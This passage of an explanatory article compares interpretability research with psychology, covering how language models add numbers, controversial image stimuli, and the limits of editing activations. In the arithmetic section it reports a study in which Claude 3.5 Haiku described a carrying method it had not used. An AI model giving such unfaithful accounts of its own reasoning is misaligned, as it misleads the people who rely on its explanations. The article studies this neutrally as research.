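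The answer is X before and after the first patch, so this test has to use the network's scores for the options rather than its final choice. Changing cue 2 in the input would produce the same pattern in the scores, but patching can also show whether the network never extracts cue 2 or extracts it and then blocks its influence, which is the closest a standard network comes to stopping early.

### How language models add and subtract

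Arithmetic is a useful test case because people know several exact methods for it, and a model could also memorise answers or combine rules of thumb. Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models that had no special training in arithmetic, using problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used patching to find the neurons that mattered most. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for the models to answer correctly.

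Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to remainders, such as whether the first number is even, or to particular digits. Several of these imprecise rules can together identify a single answer. If one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those from 140 to 160, only 158 fits all three.

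Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic on a list they wrote by hand. They switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model kept most of its accuracy because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

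On average, more of the neurons that implement relevant heuristics were active on problems Llama 3 8B got wrong than on those it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of relevant heuristics. But the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Each part fits the definition of a heuristic, but the whole is more like a weighted-additive rule with number patterns as cues, because all the neurons' contributions add up and no single neuron determines the answer. Psychologists who say that someone uses a heuristic usually mean that the person ignores some information entirely, which these models may not be doing.

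In 2025, Anthropic published a similar analysis on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, tracing how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its output described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The computation they had traced had no carrying step. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and that it learned to do the calculations separately.

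The explanation was partly right, because the model did combine 6 and 9. But it came after the answer, so it is closer to the after-the-fact explanations that Ericsson and Simon warned about than to thinking aloud. Asking the model to write out its steps first would make the comparison fairer, but it would change the calculation, because the model uses its own earlier words as input.

The evidence for the traced computation includes an intervention. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted 1995 as the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

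The traced method also predicts particular mistakes. If the rough estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. Someone who forgot to carry the 1 would give the same wrong answer. A bad estimate could also make an answer 10 too high or cause an error in a sum that needs no carrying, which a forgotten carry could not do. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two methods by checking the model's errors on such sums, without editing its internals.

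### Separate heuristics or a general method?

Later work has found that these calculations are more orderly than a "bag of heuristics". In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the main model in the earlier work. When a prompt asks which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in one layer contribute to such additions in all the tasks the researchers tested, including those with ordinary numbers.

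*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of this work by the AI company Goodfire, explains that the neurons form groups. Each group calculates the remainder when the sum is divided by a particular number. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 when dividing by 2 and 4 when dividing by 5 or 10.

These three remainders determine only the last digit of the sum, since 14 and 24 have the same remainders. The model must also represent the sum's size. Goodfire describes another representation, based on division by 100, that covers a wider range but is less precise. Llama therefore seems to combine an exact last digit with a rougher estimate of the sum's size, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

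This does not necessarily contradict Nikankin and colleagues, who also found neurons that respond to remainders. A neuron that responds only when a sum divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 4 is a narrow heuristic, but a group of neurons that covers every possible remainder is a general method for one part of the calculation. The disagreement is partly about whether to describe the individual neurons or the group.

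Other results vary with the model and the task. *All for One* (2025) reports a general-purpose set of connections that handles sums of two or three numbers, in symbols or in words. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examines a smaller Llama model after extra training on arithmetic. Probes could read the last digit of each number from the model's activations, but the activations contained almost no information about the last digit of the sum. The paper concludes that such training can produce orderly representations of numbers without producing a rule that works beyond the training range.

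How a model reads numbers may also matter. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied read numbers such as 226 as single units, which makes the school method harder to learn, and the researchers note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that was trained on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer, and learned to represent the carried number explicitly. But this was a specialised model, and the paper argues that the training data of large language models never forced them to carry systematically.

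The internal evidence supports the claim that several language models add by combining partial results in parallel. Researchers still disagree about how general this method is, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the mechanisms as still under debate. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Llama models date from 2024, and newer models may calculate differently.

### Images on which networks disagree

Internal methods are most useful when behaviour cannot distinguish between two rules, but better test items can often distinguish between them without internal evidence. Psychologists write down the rules they want to compare and work out the items for which the predictions differ. Nobody can write down the rule a typical image network uses, so Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used a program to search for such items.

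They wanted to know which of several networks classified images most like people. On ordinary test images, accurate networks nearly always agree. The program therefore started from random noise and changed the image step by step until, for example, network A saw a 7 and network B saw a 3. It tried to increase this score:

Controversy = min{P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7)}

Here P_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to the image containing a 7, and "min" means the smallest of the four values. If network A gives 7 a probability of .90 and 3 a probability of .05, while network B gives 3 a probability of .80 and 7 a probability of .10, the score is .80. If B also classifies the image as a 7, its low probability for 3 lowers the score. The researchers kept images that scored at least .75.

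Golan and colleagues compared nine networks that recognise handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. A second experiment used seven networks, 60 people and small photographs of objects.

Many images made to get different responses from two standard classifiers looked like meaningless noise to people, which counted against both networks. The networks that best predicted people's ratings had learned what images of each class look like, either in addition to or instead of learning to tell the classes apart. But none of them predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

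As with diagnostic items in psychology, the result depends on using unusual cases. The best network for digits was worse than the standard classifiers at predicting people's ratings of ordinary digits. Its advantage on the synthetic images remained when Golan and colleagues started from real digits instead of noise, which weakens the objection that these images test how networks respond to noise rather than how they normally recognise digits.

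These images show which network responds more like people, but not which cue either network uses. To find out, researchers could adapt the method by training one network on images where only shape predicts the class and another on images where only texture does. They could then synthesise images on which the two disagree and show these to a third network. They would need several copies of each reference network, because the image-synthesis program could otherwise exploit the peculiarities of a single copy. Golan and colleagues used only one copy of each network and acknowledge this as a limitation.

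### The price of editing activations

Researchers can control an experiment on a network far more tightly than one on a person. A person who has already answered a question may remember it, but researchers can rerun a network on the same sentence with one activation changed and nothing carried over from the first run. Vig and colleagues contrast this with drug trials, in which nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without the drug.

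However, an edit may put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. Suppose a neuron has a value of 0 on half of all problems and 10 on the other half. Some ablation studies would replace its value with the average, 5, which never occurs naturally. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the loss of the neuron's information or just the unusual state. This second effect can be large. In Elazar and colleagues' control, removing 585 random directions cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 56%.

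Patching is safer because each value comes from a real input, but the combination may still be unnatural. If one part of the network has the activations for "man" and the rest has those for "nurse", the later layers receive a mixture that might not occur for any sentence.

Strong edits to a network's activations add to the doubt. Goodfire's researchers increased the relevant activations to many times their natural size to change the month that Llama gave, and they call their account compelling but incomplete because the edits were so strong. In the same publication as the addition study, Anthropic's researchers tested features that make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people. They also needed unusually strong edits to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Psychologists face a similar problem when Mouselab's closed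 boxes lead people to use a different strategy, although those people are still in a state that can occur normally.

Controls can reveal some of the unintended damage from an edit. Elazar and colleagues removed random directions from BERT as one control. As another, they gave BERT back the information they had removed and retrained its final step. For the broad part of speech, accuracy recovered from 62% to 97%, so the missing information could account for the loss. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 74%, so the removal had destroyed other useful information too. Researchers can also check whether an edit still works when it stays within the range of values that ordinary inputs produce.
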